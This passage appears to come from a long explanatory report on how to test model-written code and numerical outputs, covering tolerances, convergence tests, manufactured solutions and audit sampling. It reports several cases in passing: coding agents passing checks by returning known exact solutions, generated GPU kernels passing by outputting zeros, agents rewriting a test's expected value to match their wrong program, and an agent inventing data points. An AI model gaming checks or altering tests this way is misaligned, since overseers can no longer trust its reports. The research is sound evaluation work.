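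This is one example from an older model that had only one attempt. Some of the other failures are easier to imitate. For instance, mutation tools can delete a statement, which resembles a partial fix. The bugs in the AtCoder audit also vary in how easy they are to imitate. Changing one symbol can create an off-by-one error, but the labelling model attributed 73 of the 589 bugs to a wrong greedy method, which takes the best-looking option at each step when the problem needs more planning. A program built on the wrong method may differ from a correct one almost everywhere.

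For invoices, mutants most closely resemble natural errors when the natural error is a small change. A mutant with a tax rate of 0.21 is identical to the program a model would write if it got that digit wrong. A tester who is mainly worried about wrong constants can therefore learn a lot from mutants with changed constants, and less from contest submissions that use the wrong algorithm.

### What existing tests leave out

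A program usually enters a collection of wrong programs only after failing a test. Wrong programs that pass every available test are labelled correct, so the collection lacks the errors that are hardest to detect.

Suppose a model writes 200 wrong programs, and the existing tests catch 160. A new detector catches 150 of those 160 but only 5 of the other 40, because it misses mostly the same errors as the tests. A tester who measures it only on the 160 known wrong programs gets a detection rate of 94%, but its rate on all 200 is 78%. The tester would also count the 5 other programs it catches as false alarms, because they passed the tests.

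Better tests reduce this bias but don't remove it. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues collected 596 model-written programs that compiled and passed the public examples for 41 recent Codeforces problems. Six sets of tests, including the public examples, together exposed 63 of the programs as wrong. The agent's tests caught 95% of those 63, but the figure leaves out any wrong programs that all six sets missed. The researchers therefore use it to rank the methods rather than as an absolute detection rate.

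How researchers select wrong programs can matter more than the detector. The table shows how often random inputs exposed the error in three collections of these programs. The Codeforces collection includes the submissions that Sinha and colleagues later removed because random inputs could break them.

| Programs | How researchers selected them | Exposed by random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder submissions | AtCoder had rejected them, and at least one set of tests exposed them | 83% |
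| Model-written Codeforces programs | They had passed the public examples, and at least one set of tests exposed them | 45% |
| Codeforces submissions | They had preferably passed all or many of the contest's tests | 14% |

The methods for generating random inputs also differed, so the comparison is rough. But the order is what we would expect if programs that have passed more tests are harder to catch. A tester should therefore state which tests each program has already passed, and report the detection rate separately for programs that failed early and those that passed nearly everything.

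Mutants avoid part of this bias because the tester knows what has changed before running any test. A mutant that passes every test can stay in the collection if the tester can show it is not equivalent to the original. For the rounding mutant, an invoice with a subtotal of 129.46 is enough to show this.

### When a test expects the wrong number

A test can also label a correct program as wrong. A test for a numerical program consists of an input and an expected value, and a language model that writes the test has to calculate that value. If the model miscalculates the total of the example invoice as 153.54, the test rejects every correct program and accepts any program that makes the same mistake.

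If one of 16 tests is wrong, a correct program can pass 15 and fail one, just like a near-miss program. Nunez and Najafirad's results suggest that this is common. Among programs that passed 12 to 15 of the 16 model-written tests, 53.7% were correct by the reference tests. Some of these may have had bugs that the reference tests missed, and a few may have been too slow, but many probably failed because the model-written tests were wrong.

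Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem directly in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models descriptions of 164 short programming tasks and asked for a test suite for each. They then ran the suites on 1,560 programs that a stronger reference suite had accepted and 904 that it had rejected. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
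|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94% | 67% |
| 7B | 98% | 81% |
| 14B | 97% | 71% |
| 72B | 97% | 58% |

The false alarm rates make these suites useless for labelling programs, despite their excellent detection rates. Suppose a tester has 90 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and labels them using suites like those of the 14B model. The tester would label about 74 programs as wrong, but 64 of these would be correct. If these labels were then used to score a perfect detector, it would accept those 64 programs and appear to have missed most of the errors.

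Stronger models did only somewhat better. With reasoning off, test suites written by GPT-5.1 rejected 64% of correct programs, and those written by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 56%. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, turning reasoning on reduced the share of correct programs that Opus's suites rejected from 51% to 21%. For GPT-5.1, the share rose from 61% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

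#### Correcting the expected values

In a separate run with a stricter prompt, Chen and colleagues examined why the 14B model's suites failed. Of 164 suites, 34 accepted the reference solution and 15 crashed. The other 115 ran normally but rejected the reference solution because their expected outputs were wrong.

Discarding every suite that rejects a known correct program lowered the false alarm rate to 5% or less among the Qwen2.5 suites in the table, but only 20–39% of the suites remained. Keeping the inputs and replacing each wrong expected value with the reference solution's output worked better. For the 14B model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The usable suites rejected 94.6% of wrong programs and only 3.6% of correct ones.

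The model had therefore chosen useful inputs but calculated the answers badly. The remaining 31% of suites were faulty because they required the program to raise an error on inputs that the description never mentioned. The false alarm rate was also low partly because the programs in the test came from models in the same family. It rose to 7.5% on correct programs by other models.

This repair works only if the tester has a correct program. Benchmarks normally have one, but a company that asks a model for new billing software may have no earlier version to compare it with. The company could still work out a few expected totals by hand, or take them from invoices that a bookkeeper has checked.

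#### When the reference is too strict or wrong

A reference solution can also cause false alarms, because two correct programs may behave differently where the task leaves a choice open. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier project, PatchDiff, in which reviewers could confirm errors in only 28.6% of the code changes that behaved differently from the reference. Their own method therefore requires each test to follow from the task description and pass on the reference solution. Another model then reviews every test that a change fails.

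If many accepted programs fail a new test, the test may well be wrong, but there are other possible causes. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, ran new tests on old contest solutions and found that a failure could mean an invalid test, a wrongly labelled solution or an unsuitable problem. They kept only tests on which the human solutions agreed, and removed solutions that the tests contradicted. These and other filters reduced the number of problems from 12,275 to 2,723.

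Agreement among model-written programs is a less reliable guide. In Xie and colleagues' second experiment, three accepted human solutions supplied the expected outputs, and a panel of model-written programs voted on 1,795 of them. On 15 inputs, a different answer got more votes than the expected one. The researchers confirmed 13 of these expected outputs by exhaustive calculation. The other two inputs were too large for that, but they judged the expected outputs correct because all three human solutions had passed the contest's full tests. They concluded that several model-written programs had made the same mistake in all 15 cases.

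## Tolerances and reference solutions for numerical code

A reference solution can supply the expected values for a test, but many numerical programs don't match their reference exactly even when both are correct. Their tests have to allow a small difference, and a wrong number can be close enough to pass.

### Why correct programs disagree

Computers round most fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. Python computes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. A program that splits a long sum among processors adds the numbers in a different order from one that adds them one by one, so the last digits of the two results often differ.

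The difference can grow when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, illustrate this with the quadratic formula. For x² + 10,000x + 1 = 0, the formula subtracts 10,000 from about 9,999.9998, and most of the digits cancel. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives the root as −0.00010000000111, but the correct value is −0.00010000000100. A rearranged formula avoids the subtraction and gets nearly all the digits right.

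Language models are unreliable at this kind of rearrangement. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to make 2,037 expressions more accurate, and in over 46% of cases the new expression wasn't equivalent to the original. Some rewrites dropped a variable or a condition, which can cause a much larger error than rounding does. Herbie, a conventional tool for the same job, improved 93.7% of the expressions, compared with 67.2% for the models. But the models improved 79 of the 129 expressions that Herbie couldn't.

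Many programs also approximate on purpose. A simulation of a vibrating bridge, for example, divides time into short steps, and two correct programs that use different step sizes give slightly different answers.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

Let o be a program's output and r the reference value. An *absolute tolerance* a is a fixed amount, so the test accepts the output if |o − r| ≤ a. A *relative tolerance* b grows with the reference value, so the test accepts the output if |o − r| ≤ b × |r|. Many tests add the two together:

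|o − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

The absolute part is useful when r is close to zero, where a relative tolerance would allow almost no difference.

A test can't detect errors smaller than its tolerance. With a 2% relative tolerance, a test of the example invoice accepts every total from 152.23 to 158.45, including the wrong total of 153.54. For the same reason, program P2 passed every test with a 2% tolerance, and Li and colleagues' verifier accepted every deviation just inside its limit.

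Billing software can avoid the problem by calculating in whole cents. Correct programs that follow the same rounding rules then produce identical results, so the test needs no tolerance.

### Loose tolerances in tests of GPU code

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in small GPU programs called kernels. Kernels often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and rounding to one common 16-bit format can change a number by up to about 0.4% each time. Tests of kernels therefore need fairly wide tolerances.

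KernelBench, a benchmark of model-written kernels, sets both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes how these tolerances fail on softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. One KernelBench task has 393,216 numbers in each row, so a typical probability is about 0.0000025, and an output of all zeros is well within 0.01 of the right answer. Two generated kernels passed this way without doing the calculation.

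In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested nine kernels with seeded errors, such as a constant of 0.1 instead of 0.01 or a missing factor of 0.5. A conventional check with one input size accepted all nine. Sarkar then compared the kernels' outputs with a 64-bit reference on inputs of many sizes, using a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format. This check rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones.

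A missing factor of 0.5 doubles every output, so a tolerance can hide it only if the outputs are small compared with the tolerance. Other errors depend on the input. One faulty softmax kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen sizes but on none of 10 regular sizes, where its output was right and even the tightest tolerance would not have caught the fault. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) concludes that what a check tests matters more than its threshold. It recommends checks that need no tolerance, such as testing whether repeated runs give the same output and whether the kernel works for other input sizes.

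Sarkar modelled the nine errors on documented mistakes by language models but wrote them by hand, so the results don't show how often generated kernels contain such errors.

#### Why testers don't just tighten the tolerance

A tighter tolerance can reject correct kernels. *MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a kernel generator, tested several absolute tolerances on two parts of a language model that each combine several operations.

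| Part of the model | Tolerance | Correct outputs rejected | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.001 | all | – |
| Attention | 0.01 | few enough to be usable | 2 of 5 |
| Feed-forward | 0.01 | all | – |
| Feed-forward | 0.1 | few enough to be usable | 2 of 6 |

*MKEvolve* checks the result of each operation separately. It bases each operation's tolerance on the errors of 20 correct runs, so the tolerance can be tight where the arithmetic is accurate.

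In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) found that changes loosening a test tolerance were about 2.5 times as common as changes tightening one in the histories of 11 kernel libraries. A test in vLLM, software for running language models, set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 and missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted the output. The test also compared only a small part of the output, so the loose tolerances may not have been the only reason it missed the bug.

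A reference can also be less accurate than the program under test. In one of Shi's examples, a correct kernel returned 0.00146484 and a 64-bit calculation gave about 0.00146491. The usual 16-bit reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so the test rejected the correct kernel.

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate tolerance for each output number, based on the input and on where the kernel rounds. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 mutants, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels. It also detected accuracy bugs from eight past code changes and accepted the corrected versions. This is better evidence than the mutants alone, although eight is a small number. Someone has to specify where the kernel may round, and a mistake there would make the tolerances wrong.

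### Convergence tests

For programs that approximate, a tester can also check how the error changes as the steps get smaller. The trapezoid rule, which estimates the area under a curve, is a simple example. It divides the interval into steps of width h, adds up the height of the curve at each point, and multiplies by h. The two end points get only half weight:

T = h × (f(0)/2 + f(h) + f(2h) + … + f(1)/2)

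The exact area under the curve f(x) = x² from 0 to 1 is 1/3. With 10 steps, the nine middle heights add up to 2.85 and the last point, at half weight, adds 0.5, so the estimate is 0.1 × 3.35, or 0.335. With 20 steps it is 0.33375. The table compares the correct program with two faulty ones, one that gives the last point full weight and one that uses 1.02x² instead of x².

| Program | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | Value it approaches |
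|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.335 | 0.33375 | 0.33344 | 1/3 |
| Full weight on the last point | 0.385 | 0.35875 | 0.34594 | 1/3 |
| 1.02x² instead of x² | 0.3417 | 0.34043 | 0.34011 | 0.34 |

With the wrong weight, the estimates for 10 and 20 steps are 15.5% and 7.6% too high, so both pass a tolerance of 20%. The bug can be detected from how fast the error shrinks as the number of steps grows. The correct program's error is h²/6, where h is the step width, so halving h divides the error by four. The wrong weight adds another h/2 to the result, and halving h only halves this term. Going from 10 to 20 steps therefore reduces the faulty program's error from 0.0517 to 0.0254, a factor of about two.

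A *convergence test* compares how fast the changes in the estimate shrink as the number of steps grows with the rate the theory predicts, so the tester doesn't need to know the exact area. In the correct program, the estimate changes by 0.00125 between 10 and 20 steps and by 0.00031 between 20 and 40, so the change shrinks by a factor of four. With the wrong weight, the changes are 0.02625 and 0.01281, a factor of only about two.

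The program with 1.02x² passes this test. Its changes also shrink by a factor of four because it correctly calculates the area under the wrong curve. To find this error, the tester needs an independent value for the area, such as 1/3 from the exact integral, and a tolerance below 2%.

Results can also appear to have converged when they haven't. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes a mathematics project in which Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs and the code. One calculation used the first 110 terms of a sequence to estimate a constant as 0.5212860373. Repeating it with up to 500 terms and three extrapolation methods gave 0.52128605909, so the first estimate was wrong from the eighth decimal place. Padhi trusts the second value because two of the methods agreed despite relying on different assumptions.

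### Manufactured solutions

Most problems that need a numerical program have no known exact answer. Testers can get around this with the method of *manufactured solutions*, in which they start with an answer and work out which problem it solves.

Suppose a program solves equations of the form

y′ + 2y = g(t)

where y′ is the rate at which y changes and g is an input. The tester chooses the answer y = t². Its rate of change is 2t, so the left side becomes 2t + 2t². The tester therefore gives the program g(t) = 2t + 2t² and a starting value of 0. At t = 1 the program should return a value close to 1 and get closer as the steps shrink. If the code contains 2.04 instead of 2, the results approach 0.991 instead. A convergence test alone would miss this error, because the results still approach their limit at the normal rate.

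The chosen answer has to involve every part of the program. With y = 0 and g = 0, for example, the wrong coefficient would make no difference. The tester also has to derive g without taking any numbers from the code.

#### Programs that return the chosen answer

A weakness of testing AI agents with manufactured solutions is that an agent may identify the answer without solving anything. For example, an agent given 2t + 2t² and a starting value of 0 may identify t² as the answer and simply return it.

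*Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (Linghu and Wang, 2026) measured how often a coding agent passes an accuracy check by returning the exact solution instead of computing a numerical one. An agent based on GPT-5.2 attempted each of 290 problems, such as the spread of heat or the motion of waves, five times. Of the 1,450 programs, 1,162 passed the check, which for most tasks allowed an overall error of 1%. But 125 of the passing programs returned the exact solution, usually by evaluating its formula. These were easy to find because their relative errors were below 10⁻¹⁴, far smaller than a numerical method would produce.

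The original instructions hadn't prohibited this. When Linghu and Wang required a numerical method and repeated the runs, 107 of those 125 attempts passed by solving the equation.

For 90 programs from this and related experiments, the researchers couldn't tell from the code how it produced its answer, so they changed the problem data and ran the programs again. None returned a stored or reconstructed answer, although two expert reviewers had labelled 42 of the 90 as invalid. But 28 worked only if the new problem shared some feature with the original. One type of program, for example, assumed that one component of the answer was always half the other.

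Linghu and Wang count these 28 programs as genuine solvers for the original problem, which is reasonable for measuring whether the agent can solve it. For a company that plans to use such a program on other data, they are near misses. They all passed the accuracy check on the original problem, and their limitation appeared only when the problem was changed.

A later experiment used problems with no exact solution formula instead of manufactured solutions, and kept the reference answers hidden. Of 64 programs, 34 passed the original problem, and all 34 also passed every changed version. Sixteen of the failures came from one family of problems, where the evaluation grid was too coarse for the programs' method to meet the tolerance. The same programs passed on a finer grid, so they had failed the tolerance with a valid but crude approximation.

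### Checking a generated solver against another method

A tester can also compare a program's result with one from an established program that solves the same problem. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026) used this method for simulated quantum computing. Five models wrote programs for five kinds of problem, including calculating the energy of a hydrogen molecule. Software compared each result with that of a conventional solver. If the two differed by more than the tolerance, it prompted the model to try again, for up to ten attempts.

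The strongest model, GPT-5.2, rarely failed because of invalid code. The table shows its failures in up to 800 attempts per problem.

| Problem | Failures | Wrong number | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting electrons | 762 | 0.1% | 74.5% |
| Magnetic spins | 45 | 37.8% | 2.2% |
| Dividing a network in two | 42 | 52.4% | 16.7% |
| Particles and fields | 670 | 71.3% | 16.0% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 43 | 90.7% | 0.0% |

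Wrong numbers were the most common cause of failure in every case except the interacting electrons. Baresi and colleagues conclude that, as models improve, the main failures shift from invalid code to inaccurate results.

Wrong numbers make up a larger share of a strong model's failures partly because it makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. A stronger model can still return fewer wrong numbers in total. On the hydrogen molecule, GPT-5.2 returned about 39, and the weaker Qwen3-Coder-480B about 621. When DeepSeek-V3.2 failed, it usually failed before returning a number, mostly because it mixed explanations into its code.

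The conventional solver was practical as a reference only because the problems were small. Its running time grows exponentially with problem size, so it will be too slow to provide reference solutions for the problems researchers hope to solve with quantum computers.

### When agents write their own tests

The finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how structures deform, divides an object into small pieces. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 programming tasks based on this method. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing programs in a single response, matching the reference solution in 87.1% of its trials.

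Fable was the best at programming but much less successful at writing tests. On average, only 49.9% of its tests accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty ones they were meant to catch. GPT-6 Astra led on this task with 82.6%.

Six models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it, but 249 of the submitted programs were still wrong. Hamdi and colleagues used language models to classify the weaknesses in the agents' own checks. An agent's checks could have several weaknesses, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

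| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 73.1% | The agent tested a perfect cube, but the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks too general | 70.3% | The agent treated the symmetry of a table of numbers as evidence that the formulas were right |
| Same error in the program and the test | 28.5% | The agent misread a material property in both |
| Test changed to fit the program | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected value with the program's wrong one |
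| Program changed after the last test | 6.0% | The untested change produced an impossible negative strain |
| Test too permissive | 4.4% | The tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

Loose tolerances caused few of these failures, although one agent made the same mistake as KernelBench's softmax test. More often, agents didn't test the situations in which their programs failed. The percentages are approximate because the three models that first classified the cases agreed completely on only 104 of them.

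Hamdi and colleagues then assigned programming and testing to different models. The tester could run the program but couldn't read its source code, and had to work out the expected results from the task description. In one example, Fable's first program was accurate to within about 10⁻¹¹ for an evenly stretched object. Astra tested other cases and found several errors. In one test, Astra moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved by that amount too, but it didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected it.

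With Astra as the programmer and Fable as the tester, the estimated chance of getting three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. For single responses, it was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. Some of this gain probably came from being able to run and revise the code. The researchers didn't test either model as a single agent, so they can't tell how much the separate tester contributed.

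### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

All these methods depend on the problem statement and the reference being right. Linghu and Wang found a sign error in 10 of their tasks. In a later experiment on one of these tasks, programs that solved the equation as stated returned the negative of the reference answer, and the check rejected them. When the agent could see the reference answer, it solved the equation that the answer satisfied, and its programs passed despite the error.

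Leaving out part of a model is harder to detect. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 simulated how a ceramic releases tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion reactors. Radiation creates defects that trap tritium, and heating removes some of the defects and releases tritium. The agent left the term for defect removal out of one equation, apparently because the term was missing or unclear in the research paper the agent was following. The simulation therefore overestimated how much tritium was trapped.

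Human review and extensive testing revealed the omission, but automated checks alone did not. A convergence test couldn't have found it, because a program can solve an incomplete equation accurately. A manufactured solution would have found it only if the tester had derived the problem from the complete equation.

Comparing a simulation with measurements can expose a missing term, but models of real materials rarely fit perfectly. The first version of Bhave and colleagues' model had an average error of 23.1%, and adjusting its parameters reduced this to 9.2%. A mistake that changes the result by only a few per cent would be hard to distinguish from the remaining mismatch. Adjusting parameters can also partly compensate for a missing term, so a good fit doesn't show that the equations are complete.

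The measurements can also be wrong. For a second simulation, another agent read data points from a published graph and invented some of them without expressing any doubt, so the researchers had to read the graph by hand.

Padhi's project shows how useful even a few independently known values can be. Every listed error was found by comparison with such a value, not by reading the code or proofs. One sign error spoiled two days of results before Padhi noticed that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known quantity. Another error affected only terms beyond about the 104th, so comparing only the early terms would have missed it.

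The list can't include errors that neither method found, and Padhi, who had taken only one university mathematics course, may have been less likely than a specialist to notice mistakes by reading. But the comparisons took little work. In one case, Claude had derived a result in five stages, each checked only against the one before. A 20-line script then compared the final result with seven known values, and all of them matched.

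## What evidence would show that real wrong values are caught

A company that uses a model to copy data from its invoices needs to know what share of the model's real errors its checks catch. Tests on seeded errors, mutants and contest programs don't measure this. The company needs separate figures for small and large errors, for each field, and for isolated and consistent errors.

A few studies have used natural errors. One of them, Kumar's test on real invoices, included only about 71 wrong fields, too few to estimate a separate rate for each kind of error.

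### From seeded errors to natural ones

Seeded errors are much cheaper to collect, and sometimes a tester can calculate the natural detection rate from them. Let q_k be the share of natural errors that belong to type k, and s_k the detection rate for natural errors of that type. The detection rate for all natural errors is

S = Σ q_k s_k

This is a weighted average, like a test's overall score, but its weights are the natural shares, so the tester has to know the natural mix of errors to use it. A seeded test can supply s_k only if seeded and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to detect.

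Suppose a detector rejects 95% of isolated errors and 10% of consistent ones.

| | Isolated errors | Consistent errors | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded test | 90% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary use | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |

The test would overstate the natural rate by 34 percentage points, even though its rate for each type is exactly right.

#### Knowing the natural mix

To learn the natural mix of errors, researchers have to find natural errors without relying on the detector. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for optimisation problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. Thirteen language models turned 484 problems into equations and programs, and experts examined all 6,292 results. They assigned 2,464 error labels, of which 92 (4%) concerned the objective, the quantity to minimise or maximise. But 18 of the 83 error types on the researchers'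 list (22%) concern the objective, so a test that inserted every type equally often would give these errors nearly six times their natural share.

The mix of error types matters because detection rates can differ widely between them. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) studied a database of crystal properties that software, including a language model, had extracted from research papers. In a simulation with known errors, their combined checks caught every unit error but only 57% of misread digits. S would be 91% if 80% of natural errors were unit errors and the rest were misread digits, and 66% if the shares were reversed.

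The checks caught 81% of the simulated errors across all types. The researchers chose the mix of error types to resemble their own project but didn't estimate it from data, and they warn against using the 81% to predict the catch rate in a real database.

#### Equal difficulty within a type

Manoj and colleagues also give an example in which seeded and natural errors of the same type were not equally easy to catch. Physical equations link the properties of a crystal, much as arithmetic links an invoice's subtotal, tax and total. The researchers took complete sets of published values for two crystals and inserted ten errors, one at a time. The equations exposed eight, including a unit mix-up that made a value ten times too small.

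The extraction software had made that unit mistake four times for the same crystal, and the researchers' checks caught only two. For the other two, some values the equation needed were missing or mislabeled.

The seeded test put each error into an otherwise correct record. Natural errors often occur together, for instance when a scan is poor, so a checker has fewer correct numbers to compare against. Four cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the same thing could easily happen with invoices.

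Making seeded errors look more like natural ones helps, but it can't establish that they are equally easy to detect. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* compares the two directly, using 100 solutions in which a model had made a calculation error. For the step where each solution first went wrong, the researchers drew 10,000 seeded errors. Nearly all the model's own errors appeared at least once among them, and many appeared often. Yet training on seeded errors did not teach the models to correct their own mistakes. Training is a different task from detection, but the result is a reason not to assume that seeded and natural errors are interchangeable just because they contain the same wrong numbers.

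Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare many benchmarks for detecting false statements by language models. They argue that results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones, though they don't measure the difference. They also describe a middle option, in which researchers provoke a model into making its own errors, for example by withholding information it needs.

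A company could collect real wrong values by giving its model deliberately blurred copies of invoices. The model would make the errors itself, and the clean originals would supply the true values. Blurring would probably produce too many misread digits and too few wrong formulas, so the company would still need another source for the mix of errors that occurs in normal use.

### Checking the outputs that the detector accepted

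The most direct evidence would come from checking a random sample of ordinary outputs against an independent oracle, whether or not the detector had flagged them. Checking only the flagged outputs can't show which wrong values the detector missed.

Suppose a model processes 100,000 invoices and gets 1% of them wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong results and flags 2% of the correct ones by mistake.

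| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct invoices | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

A clerk who reviews the 2,880 rejected invoices finds 900 errors. Since the detector caught every error the clerk knows about, its detection rate appears to be 100%. The other 100 errors are among the 97,120 invoices that nobody reviewed.

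Manoj and colleagues also couldn't tell from their extraction software's records how many wrong values had passed its checks. The checks had stopped 402 of 816 values and recorded a reason for each. They then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a reference they had compiled by hand, and found that 30 were defective, including some correct numbers with the wrong label. A further set of checks, which didn't use the reference, caught 21 of the 30. The three papers were unusually difficult, so the 27% defect rate is probably higher than for a typical paper.

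In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise other models' work. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". This shows that accepted outputs can contain many errors, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors the critics also missed.

Li, Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts label every output. The labels also show that checking only the final number can miss many errors. Up to 31.1% of the outputs with the correct optimal value, depending on the language model, still had an error in their equations or code. But the test problems came from benchmarks, and the main score for natural errors combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, so it isn't a detection rate.

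#### Choosing an independent oracle

Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders*, a mainly conceptual paper, that an oracle's mistakes must not be correlated with those of the system it checks. An answer from another language model doesn't meet this standard, because an audit that relied on it would count every shared mistake as a correct output.

For invoices, a clerk can read the paper without seeing the model's output. A smudged 12 may look more like 21 to someone who has just seen 21 on the screen. For quantities, the company's own delivery records are even better evidence.

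### How many outputs to check

If a detector misses a share m of natural errors, the probability that it catches all n errors in a test is (1 − m)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with no misses, about 3/n. Catching all of 300 natural errors therefore bounds the miss rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for a model that never solves a problem in 128 attempts. The model's chance of solving it in one attempt could still be as high as 2.3%.

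A perfect score on a few errors is weak evidence that a detector is reliable. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained on synthetic errors to find false statements in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers checked 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 with genuine errors. One detector caught all 20, but its miss rate on such errors could still be as high as 14%.

If 1% of invoices are wrong, someone has to check about 30,000 random invoices to find 300 natural errors. Bounding the miss rate at 1% for each of ten kinds of error would take about 300,000 invoices, even if all ten were equally common. Most companies would have to accept a looser bound, such as 10%, which would require catching 30 errors without a miss.

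#### Sampling the accepted outputs

The audit takes much less work if a clerk already reviews every rejected invoice, because it then only has to cover accepted ones. If one accepted invoice in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of n accepted invoices contains no errors with probability 0.999^n. This probability falls to 5% at about 3,000 invoices, so an auditor needs to check that many for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

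Even a sample of 3,000 invoices gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 of the 97,120 accepted invoices and finds three errors. At that rate, the detector missed about 97 errors among the 97,120 invoices. It caught 900, so its estimated detection rate is 900/997, or 90%. But the 95% Wilson interval for three errors in 3,000 runs from 0.034% to 0.29%, which corresponds to 33 to 285 missed errors. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

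The auditor can improve this by sampling suspicious outputs more heavily. When Manoj and colleagues ranked the records in their simulation by a suspicion score, the top 10% contained 64% of the errors. The auditor could check every accepted invoice in the most suspicious tenth and one in 100 of the rest, then count each error in the second group as 100 errors. Leaving out the second group would bring back the original bias, because a detector is most likely to miss errors that look normal.

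The audit also has to specify whether it counts fields or whole records. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, tested GPT-5 on extracting personal information from documents. It got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the outputs had every field right. A detector that flags a correct field in a record with an error elsewhere would count as successful in an audit of records but not in an audit of fields.

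### Mistakes in the reference answers

When errors are this rare, the oracle's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose the clerk who audits the 3,000 accepted invoices misreads 0.5% of them. The audit then reports about 15 false disagreements along with the three real misses. If the company counts all 18 as misses, its estimate of the detection rate falls from 90% to 61%. At the 3% error rate that Singh and colleagues estimated for their reference records, the audit would report about 90 false disagreements.

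The company can avoid most of this by having a second person check each disagreement, which in the first case means rereading only 18 invoices. This check will miss invoices that the clerk and the model misread in the same way. To estimate how common those are, the second person should also reread a random sample of the invoices on which the clerk and the model agreed.

Goh and Mueller found that many of their models' apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmark's reference answers. They report mistakes in every public structured-output benchmark they examined. It is hard to judge how serious the problem is because they give no error rates and their company, Cleanlab, sells the software they used to find the mistakes.

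Wrong reference values can also make the difference between a good system and a bad one look smaller. In Manoj and colleagues' simulation, removing suspected errors from the training data reduced a prediction model's average error by 22%. The same improvement appeared to be only 16% when measured against test data that still contained errors.

### Rare errors and false alarms

In the example with 100,000 invoices, only 900 of the 2,880 rejections are real errors, or about 31%. In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, s the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

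es / (es + (1 − e)f)

If a better model gets only 0.1% of invoices wrong, the share of alarms that are real falls from 31% to about 4%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

Benchmarks usually contain far more errors than ordinary outputs do, which makes alarms look more trustworthy. In Manoj and colleagues' simulation, 85% of flagged records were wrong when 15% of records contained errors, but only 55% were wrong when 5% did. Most of this drop occurred because errors were rarer, since the share would have fallen to about 63% even if the detection and false alarm rates had stayed the same. The checks also seem to have raised more false alarms on cleaner data. One check, which compares each value with a model's prediction, flagged 2.5% of correct records when 15% of records were wrong, but 4.5% when none were.

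The detector that caught all 20 errors in *HalluPeer* also raised false alarms on 22.1% of the 1,141 reviews without a known error. That is about 252 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms were real. A person using it would still have to read nearly a quarter of the reviews.

A small test on clean outputs can also underestimate false alarms. Xu and colleagues measured how often an untrained model appeared to have learned to solve new problems. A rule that required at least two correct answers produced no false alarms in one comparison of 25 problems, but its false alarm rate over 110 comparisons was 5.8%. A company should therefore test its detector on several sets of clean invoices before relying on a low false alarm rate.

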